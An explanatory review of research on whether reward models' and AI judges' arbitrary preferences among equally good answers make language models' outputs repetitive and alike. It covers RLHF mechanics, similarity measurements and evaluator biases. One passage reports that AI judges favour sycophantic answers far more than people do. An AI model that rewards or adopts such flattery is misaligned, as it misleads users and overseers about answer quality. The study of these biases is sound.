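# Do reward models' arbitrary preferences make AI systems write and think alike?

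## How models are scored, and what it means for answers to be equally good

Large language models are programs that learn to write by predicting text. Pretraining on a large collection of documents gives a model its knowledge and command of language. Post-training then turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, largely by scoring its answers and making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from evaluators: human raters, reward models (models trained on comparisons to give each answer a single number) and AI judges (general language models prompted to rate or compare answers). Several research groups have found that assistants' answers to open-ended requests resemble one another. One proposed explanation is that evaluators have to rank answers even when they are equally good, and the model then learns that ranking.

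The request "Write a metaphor about time" has become a standard example. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sent it to 25 models fifty times each, with "involving" in place of "about". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models, which compared time to a river, a sculptor, a pickpocket, a weaver, a glacier, a candle and some thirty other things. A teacher would accept most of these answers.

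### From base model to assistant

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues the text it is given, so it does not reliably carry out the request. Lambert's (2025) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that follows a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Given the metaphor prompt, a base model might write the next line of a homework sheet. It can still produce the metaphors, because after the words "Time is a" it assigns some probability to every possible next word, including "river" and "pickpocket".

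Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to answer requests. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict each answer word by word. If an example answer calls time a river, training on it makes "river" more probable. Contractors wrote the example answers for InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). More recent recipes rely on answers written by other models. The openly documented Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million examples, most of them generated by models such as GPT-4o, according to Lambert.

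Preference tuning brings in comparisons. The model writes several answers to one request, and a rater says which is better. Ouyang and colleagues gave each labeller between four and nine answers to rank, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per request. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Leaving out refinements, the training maximises the average of

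r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where x is the request, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π(y | x) the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_ref(y | x) the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The second term is the KL penalty. It charges the model for departing from the reference model, and its strength β limits how far training can turn a small score gap into a dominant answer. The reward depends on one answer at a time, so it does not fall when the model offers the river for the five-hundredth time. Only the penalty counts against such repetition, and only to the extent that the reference model's own answers were varied.

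Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It widens the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one, again relative to a reference model. The evaluator is then the person or system that labelled the pairs.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) sets the reward with a mechanical check instead of a learned evaluator, such as whether the final number matches the known solution or the code passes its tests. No such check exists for a metaphor about time, so RLVR never scores one. It does change the same network that writes the metaphors, so it can alter them as a side effect.

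Real pipelines are more complicated than this sequence. According to Lambert, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages: a small round of SFT, large-scale RLVR, more SFT on about 800,000 examples selected largely from the model's own output, and a final stage that mixed verifiable rewards with reward models. For several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, developers first train a set of specialist models and then distil their skills into one final model. Developers also extend reinforcement learning to requests without a checkable answer by writing rubrics, which are prompt-specific checklists that an AI judge uses to score answers. An evaluator can therefore influence training at several points, including when developers choose answers for the SFT data.

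### How a tie becomes a ranking

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden strength and takes the chance that A beats B to be A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the answer's score, turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

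If two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of three gives it 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and no particular score means "good enough". Developers fit the scores by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all their comparisons.

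The formula can give two answers the same score, but the usual label records only a winner and a loser. A rater comparing the river and the pickpocket must pick one, and on that single comparison the loss keeps falling as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's. Some interfaces do allow ties. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labellers to use them for outputs of similar quality, yet the loss function they give has terms only for a preferred answer and a less preferred one. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties, and then reduced the ratings to a binary label. A widely used prompt for AI judges, which Lambert reprints, lets the judge choose A, B or a tie.

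Near-ties are common in preference data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that comparisons, especially between similar outputs, have no unambiguous right answer, and that such pairs played a large part in its training. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give an example from a public Anthropic dataset in which a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in and the other asks what kind of program, yet the dataset marks one as better.

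The effect of a forced choice depends on how raters break ties. If they in effect toss a coin, the river and the pickpocket each win half the time over many comparisons, and the best-fitting gap between their scores is zero. Liu and colleagues show this with a version of Bradley–Terry that includes ties. When raters break ties at random, an ordinary reward model understates real differences in quality, but it still scores equal answers equally, so the forced choice does not, on average, create a preference.

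If raters with no real preference pick the river 60% of the time, perhaps because it is familiar, the best fit gives the river a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A real difference in quality could produce the same lead.

Real datasets fall between these cases, because they are finite. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers usually collected one label per comparison, and their labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time. With so few labels, one kind of answer can win more often than it should by chance. If the reward model learns this imbalance, the effect on the language model is the same as that of a real preference. But another developer's data could as easily favour a different kind of answer, so chance imbalances can make a model repetitive without making it resemble other developers' models.

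Lambert's rule of thumb is that preference data from AI judges has less noise but more bias than preference data from humans. Developers often run an AI judge at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from its output. The judge then tends to give the same verdict on the same pair of answers every time, and any bias it has does not average out.

### Equally good answers, and answers that are alike

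The acceptable answers to a request are those that informed people would rate as about equally good. An evaluator quirk is a systematic preference among acceptable answers that no difference in quality justifies. The clearest cases are requests with a short list of right answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for reward models, includes the request "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. A reward model that regularly scores red well above green has a quirk. The benchmark also takes the size of such preferences into account, since the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones.

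It is harder to judge whether two metaphors are equally good. Some readers find the river hackneyed and would mark it down, and if informed people generally agreed with them, an evaluator that ranked it first would be clearly wrong about quality. The two metaphors may also get the same mean rating when half of a panel loves the pickpocket and half dislikes it, while everyone finds the river fine. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent human judgements per item, enough to reveal such splits. Both answers count as acceptable under the definition, but the tie between them comes from disagreement, and a single score doesn't show this.

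"Alike" can mean two things. Within-model repetition means that one model gives nearly the same answer each time someone asks the same question. Between-model convergence means that different models give nearly the same answer. If one assistant always offers the river and another always offers the weaver, both are repetitive, but they have not converged. A user could get variety by consulting both, but not if both always said "river".

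Answers can also converge in different respects. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates content, which is what a response says, from form, which is how it says it. Form covers phrasing, length and layout, such as whether a metaphor appears in one sentence or under a bold heading, and whether an offer of more metaphors follows it. Content is the idea or example chosen. Literary critics call the subject of a metaphor (here, time) the tenor and the thing it is compared to the vehicle, and the choice of vehicle is a convenient measure of content. Opinion is a kind of content that deserves separate treatment. It hardly arises with metaphors, but it matters a good deal when a user asks whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. If several models answered that question in bullet points, the shared format would not be evidence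 that they agreed about the charge.

### What would have to be true

For evaluators' arbitrary preferences to make different models write and think alike, four things have to hold:

1. Evaluators rank acceptable answers instead of leaving them level.
2. The ranking is systematic. It favours the same kind of answer again and again, and does not cancel out as noise.
3. Training amplifies the ranking, so that a slight lead in score becomes a large lead in how often the model gives the answer.
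4. The evaluators behind different models share the preference.

A quirk in one developer's reward model would be enough to make that developer's model repeat itself. Convergence between different developers' models requires shared preferences, and there are reasons to expect some sharing. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or off-the-shelf reward models, so several assistants can be trained using the same evaluator or the same judge's labels. Human raters at different companies may also have similar tastes.

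However, models could become alike without evaluators' influence, so any test of the explanation has to rule out other causes. Pretraining may already make a model more likely to choose the river before anyone scores an answer, as Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026). Models may also learn a stock format or idea by imitating SFT data. Models trained on other models' output may inherit their habits. For example, the SFT data for Olmo 3, an open model examined in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), came partly from QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and three GPT models. Serving settings, such as a low temperature, may make a model return its most likely answer more often than its underlying probabilities would suggest.

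These causes can also combine. If a teacher model prefers the river because its own reward model did, a student trained on the teacher's answers can acquire the preference without being trained with that reward model.

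## How alike the outputs are: measurements within and between models

Jiang and colleagues measured how similar models' outputs are, and later studies build on or dispute their measurement. They drew about 26,000 open-ended requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and picked 100 to test models with. Besides the metaphor about time, the 100 included requests for a motto for a social media page about success and a short description of a range of iPhone cases. Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times, with settings that kept most of its randomness. The temperature was 1.0, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. The top-p of 0.9 removed only the least likely next words, which together hold a tenth of the probability.

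### Similarity scores from embeddings

Fifty answers from each of 25 models make 1,250 answers to one request, or about 780,000 pairs. Nobody could read and compare them all, so Jiang and colleagues used embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows u and v:

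similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in the two lists, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Some studies report the distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity.

Jiang and colleagues measured within-model repetition by averaging the similarity over all pairs among a model's 50 answers to a request. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. They measured between-model convergence by comparing answers from different models, and the average similarity for pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with GPT-4o. By comparison, randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

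Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in describing the phone cases. Two Qwen models produced the same motto, but this is weaker evidence of convergence because one company makes both.

Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many models had written them, which averaged about eight. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, the count would be one. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the answers did not depend on which model wrote them. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 human writers, so it is hard to say whether eight is high.

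### A stricter comparison

Schaeffer and colleagues object to using random pairs as the baseline. For example, a blurb for an invented religion and an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air share neither topic nor vocabulary, so almost any two writers' answers to the same request would look alike by comparison. A fairer baseline pairs answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

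Jiang and colleagues shared their data from 43 openly downloadable models, and Schaeffer and colleagues searched the answers to 50 of the requests for pairs that expressed different ideas. For all 50, they grouped the answers by running a clustering algorithm on the embeddings. For 15 of them, they also had Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers per request and assign each one to a core idea. The median similarity of different-idea pairs was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with Claude's labels, and many of the pairs passed the thresholds Jiang and colleagues had used.

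| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, whatever the idea (Jiang and colleagues) | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, by clustering (Schaeffer and colleagues) | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, by Claude's labels (Schaeffer and colleagues) | 54% | 20% |

The same-model figures come from a run with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. Ordinary sampling gave figures at least as high.

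A score above 0.8 therefore does not show that two answers share an idea. Still, pairs of answers from the same model pass 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs expressing different ideas. This is evidence that models repeat themselves, but it bears less directly on whether different models converge. The lowest average similarity between two models is 0.71, which is about what different ideas score, so on embeddings alone, the least similar pairs of models could be offering quite different ideas.

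The stricter comparison may also be too strict. Models wrote all the answers, so any shared habits of phrasing or layout would also raise the similarity of pairs with different ideas. Answers from people would help settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set from crowdworkers but did not use it because they suspected that language models had written most of it.

### One dominant metaphor

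The best-known figure in the Hivemind paper shows the answers to the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers' embeddings along the two directions in which they varied most. The answers formed two clusters, a larger one centred on time as a river and a smaller one on time as a weaver.

When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and twelve topics, the two main directions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, so a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the differences between answers. Clustering methods using more dimensions found more than two groups for every topic, and one method found between 22 and 41.

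A simpler check is to record what each answer compares time to. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model do this for their 750 answers. The river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1%. In the data from Jiang and colleagues it was 90.2%, and weaving's share was 3.3%.

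The answers therefore share one dominant metaphor, with many rare ones and no second cluster. This corrects the original description, but it is also good evidence that different models converge on this request. Each model wrote 50 of the 750 answers, so the 604 that mention a river must have come from at least 13 of the 15 models.

Time is also an unusually favourable topic for the Hivemind claim. Of the twelve topics, which included love, travel and the Internet, it was the one on which each model's own answers were most repetitive. Across all twelve, the most common idea for each topic accounted for an average of 48% of the answers that a language model could classify. The river has been a familiar metaphor for time since Heraclitus, so a group of people might favour it too.

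### Counting one-word answers

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) measured similarity by counting exact matches instead of using embeddings. He gave 105 models from more than twenty developers 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and told them to reply with one word. He merged plurals and spelling variants before counting.

With one-word answers, oak and elm count as different even though they are on the same topic. There is no similarity threshold to choose, and a shared style cannot make two different answers match. In a pilot with longer answers, Baidu's Ernie 4.5 was the clearest outlier on an embedding measure, but this was due to its wordiness and formatting. When Ernie had to answer in one word, it was more conventional than most of the other models.

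Oak made up 95% of all answers to the tree question, hammer 95% of answers for tools, and rose 92% for flowers. The top answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category. Answers varied much more in some categories, such as virtues, where the top answer, honesty, made up only 23%. Even for the request "Pick a word", which allows any word in the language, 46% of answers were "serendipity".

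Parikh scores each model by how unusual its answers are among those of the other models. The score for a single answer a, called its surprisal, is

s(a) = −log₂( (count(a) + 1) / (N + V) )

where count(a) is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave in the category, and V is the number of different answers in the category. The added 1 keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. Oak scores about 0.1 bits, whereas a tree that no other model named scores nearly 10. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers, and each extra bit means that its answers are half as likely among the other models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, at 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, at 5.30.

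The census also shows that a model can repeat itself without matching other models. When asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight runs, although cheddar is the conventional choice. But models that avoid the most popular answer tend to choose the same alternative. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard.

Parikh found that neither small or eccentric models nor the one-word instruction explained the concentration. Answers from the 87 models from major developers were slightly more concentrated than those from the full set, and oak still led with 95% when the instruction was removed. The instruction did affect names, since models limited to one word favoured Picasso as a painter, but their free replies most often began with Vincent van Gogh.

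Word frequency explains only part of why models give the same answers. More common words tended to get more answers, but the top answer was the most common word among those given in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in word frequency among the 122 words that models picked. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have had an average share of 12%, compared with the 63% that Parikh observed.

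The test rules out word frequency as the main explanation, but not pretraining. Books and websites could present the carrot as the standard example of a vegetable even though they mention potatoes more often.

### Comparison with human answers

People also have favourite examples. In published norms, which record how often people gave each example first, 31% of people named oak as their first tree. Parikh could compare the models with these norms for 20 of the categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. The models also rarely gave some answers that are common among people. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of people but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers.

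The two procedures differ in ways that affect the size of the gap. People listed as many examples as they could, and the norms count the first one, while the models gave a single answer. The participants were American undergraduates in about 2004, and a broader population would probably have given more varied answers. The choice of 20 categories also favours ones with an obvious standard example. One of the exceptions reflects where the participants lived. When asked for a country, 66% of them named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France and Canada.

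Pooling eight answers from each model also makes it hard to separate a model repeating itself from different models agreeing. Parikh therefore gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's. This is the clearest evidence in the census of convergence between models, since a model that repeats itself gains no extra votes.

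An earlier study, *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025), gave three creativity tests to 102 people and seven models from different companies. In one, the Alternative Uses Test, participants list creative uses for an everyday object such as a fork. The average distance between two people's lists was 0.738, compared with 0.459 between two models' lists. The models' individual answers were about as original as people's, so the lack of variety appeared only when models were compared with each other.

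Wenger and Kenett relied on embeddings, but they dealt with part of the problem that Schaeffer and colleagues raise. People and models answered the same questions, so a shared topic would have made both groups' answers more similar. They also repeated the analysis using only one-word uses to reduce the influence of phrasing. The gap narrowed but remained, at 0.850 for people and 0.708 for models. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

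### Stories and emotional support

One-word answers show nothing about a model's tone, style or way of organising a longer text. A model's favourite tree also shows little about its opinions, which researchers study with surveys.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between models and people for longer texts. It used 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories, along with stories of 200 to 300 words that people had posted in reply. Ten models wrote stories for the same prompts. A judge then read three stories at a time, one of them as a reference, and decided which of the other two had the more similar narrative.

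Human judges assessed 100 of these sets. In 28 of them, a model had written the reference, and the judges chose between a person's story and one by a different model. They chose the model's story 91% of the time. This is evidence that different models converge on similar plots, although the sample is small.

Automated methods, which agreed with the human judges about 80% of the time, extended the test to tens of thousands of sets. For most of the larger models, a story was closer to a second story by the same model than to the alternative in 80% to 90% of comparisons. For people, the figure was 30.8%, so a person's story usually resembled a model's story more than it resembled another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that models write something like an average story. If human stories scatter widely around a centre and model stories sit close to it, a person's story will often be closer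 to a model's story than to another person's.

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, studied much longer stories, of about 5,000 words each. They collected 10,272 published stories by people, had a language model work out a prompt that could have led to each one, and gave the prompts to five models. A language model then recorded 304 features of every story, such as whether the timeline jumps around. The narrator explained the theme in 77% of the models' stories and 52% of people's. There was no subplot in 79% of the models' stories, compared with 57% of people's. People's stories also varied more, lying on average 22% further from the centre of their group.

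Two parts of the design made these results more likely. Russell and colleagues looked for features that distinguish one source from another, so some separation between people and models was likely. The human group also contains many authors, while each model is a single source. The models could still be told apart from one another. A classifier using only narrative features correctly identified which of the five models, or a person, had written a story 68% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

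Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, used the same stories to ask how much of the likeness comes from the prompt. He compared the distance between two models' stories for one prompt, D_same, with the distance when the second model had answered a similar but different prompt, D_matched. His index is

(D_matched − D_same) / D_matched

and its average was 0.41, so stories from the same prompt were 41% closer. Leaving out the features that seemed most closely tied to each prompt barely changed this, but it removed only about two of the 213 features he used. He left out the human stories, because the prompts derived from them. The index therefore cannot show that models converge more than people would, as five human authors who followed the same detailed prompt would also write stories with much in common.

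Models' replies can also be alike in structure. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) classified the moves that people and six models make when they comfort someone, such as validating a feeling or paraphrasing what the person said. A single template for the order of these moves fitted 83% to 90% of the models' replies, and 60% to 83% of those in a separate sample. Human replies were more varied. Two replies could follow the template without sharing a sentence, so counting exact matches would not detect this similarity.

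### Change over time

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, and compared only models that different companies released at around the same time. The average distance between models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the Alternative Uses Test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the 100 Hivemind requests. The decline appeared whichever model represented each company. Because distance was measured with embeddings, the decline could partly reflect increasingly similar formatting.

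The one-word answers Parikh collected from models show a less uniform pattern. Successive versions of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen gave more conventional answers. Claude did too until its fifth generation, when several models moved away from the common answers. When he compared models of similar size, he found no clear trend across the major developers as a whole.

Repetition within models also persists. Schaeffer and colleagues measured newer models in the same way as Jiang and colleagues and found an average similarity of 0.805.

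### Size and cause

These measurements show that models converge on some requests, and roughly how much. On one-word questions, models give their most common answer about twice as often as people give theirs. Models' stories resemble one another more than they resemble stories by human writers. For everyday open-ended requests, the size of the effect is uncertain because nobody has collected matching human answers.

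The cause of the similarity is harder to identify. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination from other models' output as possible causes but do not choose between them. If a model compares time to a river in nine answers out of ten, the answers look the same whether it learned the comparison from books, example answers or a reward model.

Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but the earlier one had a surprisal score of 1.61 and the later one 3.23. The earlier version gave the same word all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, and the later one in only 7. Training after the base model must account for most of this difference. But it included both continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, so the comparison does not isolate the evaluator's effect.

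The same trained model can also look more or less conventional depending on how a company runs it. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, the two DeepSeek models' scores moved closer together, to 1.48 and 2.03. He also tested 25 models that can answer with or without a stage of written reasoning. They averaged 1.54 with their usual settings and 2.10 with reasoning turned off. To find out whether evaluators contribute, researchers have to examine the scores that evaluators give and follow a model's answers during training.

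## How evaluators score answers that people rate as equal

To check whether evaluators rank acceptable answers, researchers need to know which answers people find equally good. Most preference datasets have too few labels per comparison to show this. Jiang and colleagues took 50 of their open-ended requests, with 15 answers to each, and had 25 people rate every answer from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. For ten pairs of answers per request, 25 people also said which answer they preferred and how strongly, which gave another 12,500 labels. People often disagreed about which answer in a pair was better.

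### Correlations with human ratings

Jiang and colleagues scored the same answers with six reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. The language models' scores came from perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a given model. To isolate answers of similar quality, they dropped those with unusually high or low human ratings. The scores tracked human ratings less closely on the 598 answers left by the strictest cut-off than on all 750.

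| Source of the score | Correlation with people, all 750 answers | Correlation on the 598 of similar quality |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B reward model | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Reward Gemma 27B v0.2 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| QRM Gemma 27B reward model | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o as a judge of overall quality | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Perplexity under Qwen2.5 14B | 0.40 | 0.30 |
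| Perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that evaluators are poorly calibrated on answers of similar quality. But narrowing the range of quality lowers any correlation, even if the evaluator scores every answer exactly as before. A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

r is the correlation over the full range of human ratings, r′ is the correlation over the narrower range, and u is the spread of ratings in the narrower range as a fraction of the spread in the full range. If dropping the extreme answers cut the spread by 30%, a correlation of 0.40 would fall to 0.29.

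This seems to account for most of the drop, because the correlations for perplexity, which isn't a measure of quality, also fell by a little over a quarter for most of the language models. The correlations for four of the six reward models fell by more, between 33% and 39%, so this may not explain the whole drop. But with 598 answers, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.04, which is roughly the size of the extra drop.

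Correlation is also the wrong tool for finding a quirk. Suppose all the answers to a request were equally good and their average ratings differed only by chance. An ideal evaluator would give them nearly identical scores, while a biased one might always score the river five points higher. Both would show a correlation of about zero with the human ratings. Jiang and colleagues write that reward models give diverging scores to equally good answers, but they offer this as a reason for running the experiment. Correlations cannot confirm it because they ignore the size of score gaps. The correlations also don't show whether evaluators favour common answers over rare ones.

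Correlations were also lower for disputed answers. For perplexity under Gemma 2 9B, the correlation fell from 0.35 over all the answers to 0.16 over a subset of 123 disputed answers. Disagreement makes an average rating less certain, which by itself lowers the correlation. The subsets are also small, and the most disputed one has only 15 answers.

### Questions with several right answers

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 avoids most of these problems by using answers that are equally good by design. Malik and colleagues wrote 102 prompts like the one about rainbow colours, each with several right answers and several wrong ones. A reward model scores every answer separately, and its result depends on two conditions. Every right answer must beat every wrong one, and the smallest such lead must exceed the spread among the right ones:

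lowest right − highest wrong > highest right − lowest right

Suppose a reward model scores red 5.0, green 4.4, violet 3.8 and the wrong answer, brown, 3.2. It meets the first condition because every right answer scores higher than brown. It fails the second because violet beats brown by only 0.6, while red beats violet by 1.2. A language model trained on these scores would increase its score more by replacing violet with red than by replacing brown with violet. If brown scored 1.0 instead, violet would beat it by 2.8 and the reward model would meet both conditions.

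This test is more direct than a correlation with human ratings. It doesn't require inferring from noisy ratings that red and violet are equally good answers, and it accounts for the size of the score gaps, which is what training responds to.

Malik and colleagues list 21 leading evaluators, whose Ties scores range from 67.2 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 90.6 out of 100. The evaluator with the best average over the whole benchmark, a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 81.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an AI judge, scored 81.1. Most leading evaluators therefore score right answers fairly close together compared with the gap between right and wrong answers, but none does so every time.

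A reward model can get a high score even if it prefers some right answers to others. In the example with brown at 1.0, the reward model passes, yet red has a 77% chance of beating violet under the Bradley–Terry formula. The score also combines both conditions, so a low score could come from ranking wrong answers too high or from strong preferences among right ones.

Results depend heavily on how developers train the reward model. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, all on pairs with one winner and one loser. The best ones they built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 on Ties with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another, and 87.6 with the two combined. Size also mattered. With the combined data, a reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 60.6, and one built on the 70-billion-parameter version scored 83.1. A reward model trained on forced choices can therefore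 avoid strong preferences among right answers.

Developers have little incentive to select for this, though. Malik and colleagues compared benchmark scores with performance on maths, coding and knowledge tests, none of which rewards variety. Ties scores were less closely related to that performance than scores on most other parts of the benchmark.

AI judges sometimes give answers equal scores because they often rate on a short scale. When Malik and colleagues asked judges for ratings from 1 to 10, the judges tended to give several answers the same number. *IRPM* (2026) describes a generative reward model, which produces its scores by writing text, and reports exact ties in an average of 8.2% of comparisons. The paper treats ties as a weakness and removes many of them by averaging eight scores per answer. That makes sense on a benchmark where each pair has a designated winner, but it could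 also rank one answer above another when the two are equally good.

Evaluators can also score different wordings of the same correct answer differently. In an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model based on Qwen3-32B scored answers to a question about the capital of Italy and gave "Rome" the highest score, ahead of "It is Rome" and "Rome, also known as The Eternal City". Brevity may be a real merit here, so the preference isn't clearly arbitrary. It is often unclear whether a preference about style is arbitrary, and researchers need human judgements of the same answers to find out.

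### Changing the style and keeping the content

An answer with bullet points usually differs from a plain one in other ways too, so comparing natural answers cannot isolate the effect of the bullets. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature, for example by turning a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list. The model then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.

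The study tested five features, with 100 questions for each: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each question, four reward models and three AI judges chose between two versions of an answer. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority view counted as the human verdict.

Two measures summarise the results:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the version with more of the feature.
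- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the evaluator's choice conflicts with the human majority.

Across the five features, miscalibration averaged 39.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated preferences with how much more of a feature one version of an answer had than the other. The average correlation was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, so having more of a feature tended to help an answer with the reward model and slightly hurt it with people.

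The results vary widely by feature, which the average doesn't show. Reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people usually did too, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of pairs. If people consistently prefer lists for these questions, the versions are not equally good, and the reward models' preference is not a quirk under the definition used here, though it could still lead every assistant to answer in lists.

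Reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time when one version of an answer was vague or full of jargon. These disagreements are mostly mistakes about quality, since people tended to think that version was worse. The AI judges' preference for sycophancy came closest to being arbitrary. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

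The 39.4% figure is hard to interpret. If people are indifferent between two versions, the majority of three votes is close to random, and even an unbiased evaluator will conflict with it about half the time. People could also vote for a tie, and the formula counts a majority for a tie as a majority for the version with less of the feature. Skew is a more reliable measure because one can compare an evaluator's skew with people's skew on the same pairs. Before Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on counterfactual examples, the two skews differed by an average of 20.5 percentage points.

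Some of these preferences may start as small imbalances in the training data. All four reward models learned from the same Skywork collection, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its comparisons. When only one of two answers had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. If the answers differed in nothing else, the best-fitting score gap for jargon would be small, at ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. Yet the reward models chose the jargon-filled version far more often than people did. Either they amplified the imbalance, or jargon came with other things that the labellers liked.

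### Bold text, lists and emojis

The effect of formatting is easier to isolate, because a researcher can remove formatting without changing the words. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested seven evaluators on 200 pairs of answers for each format. Each pair consisted of an answer that contained the format and the same answer with it removed. An evaluator with no preference would choose the formatted version about half the time.

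| Evaluator | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (AI judge) | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic (AI judge) | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 75% | 85% |
| Pairwise model, Llama 3 8B | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.75% | 47.75% |
| FsfairX reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias reward model | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% | 30.5% |
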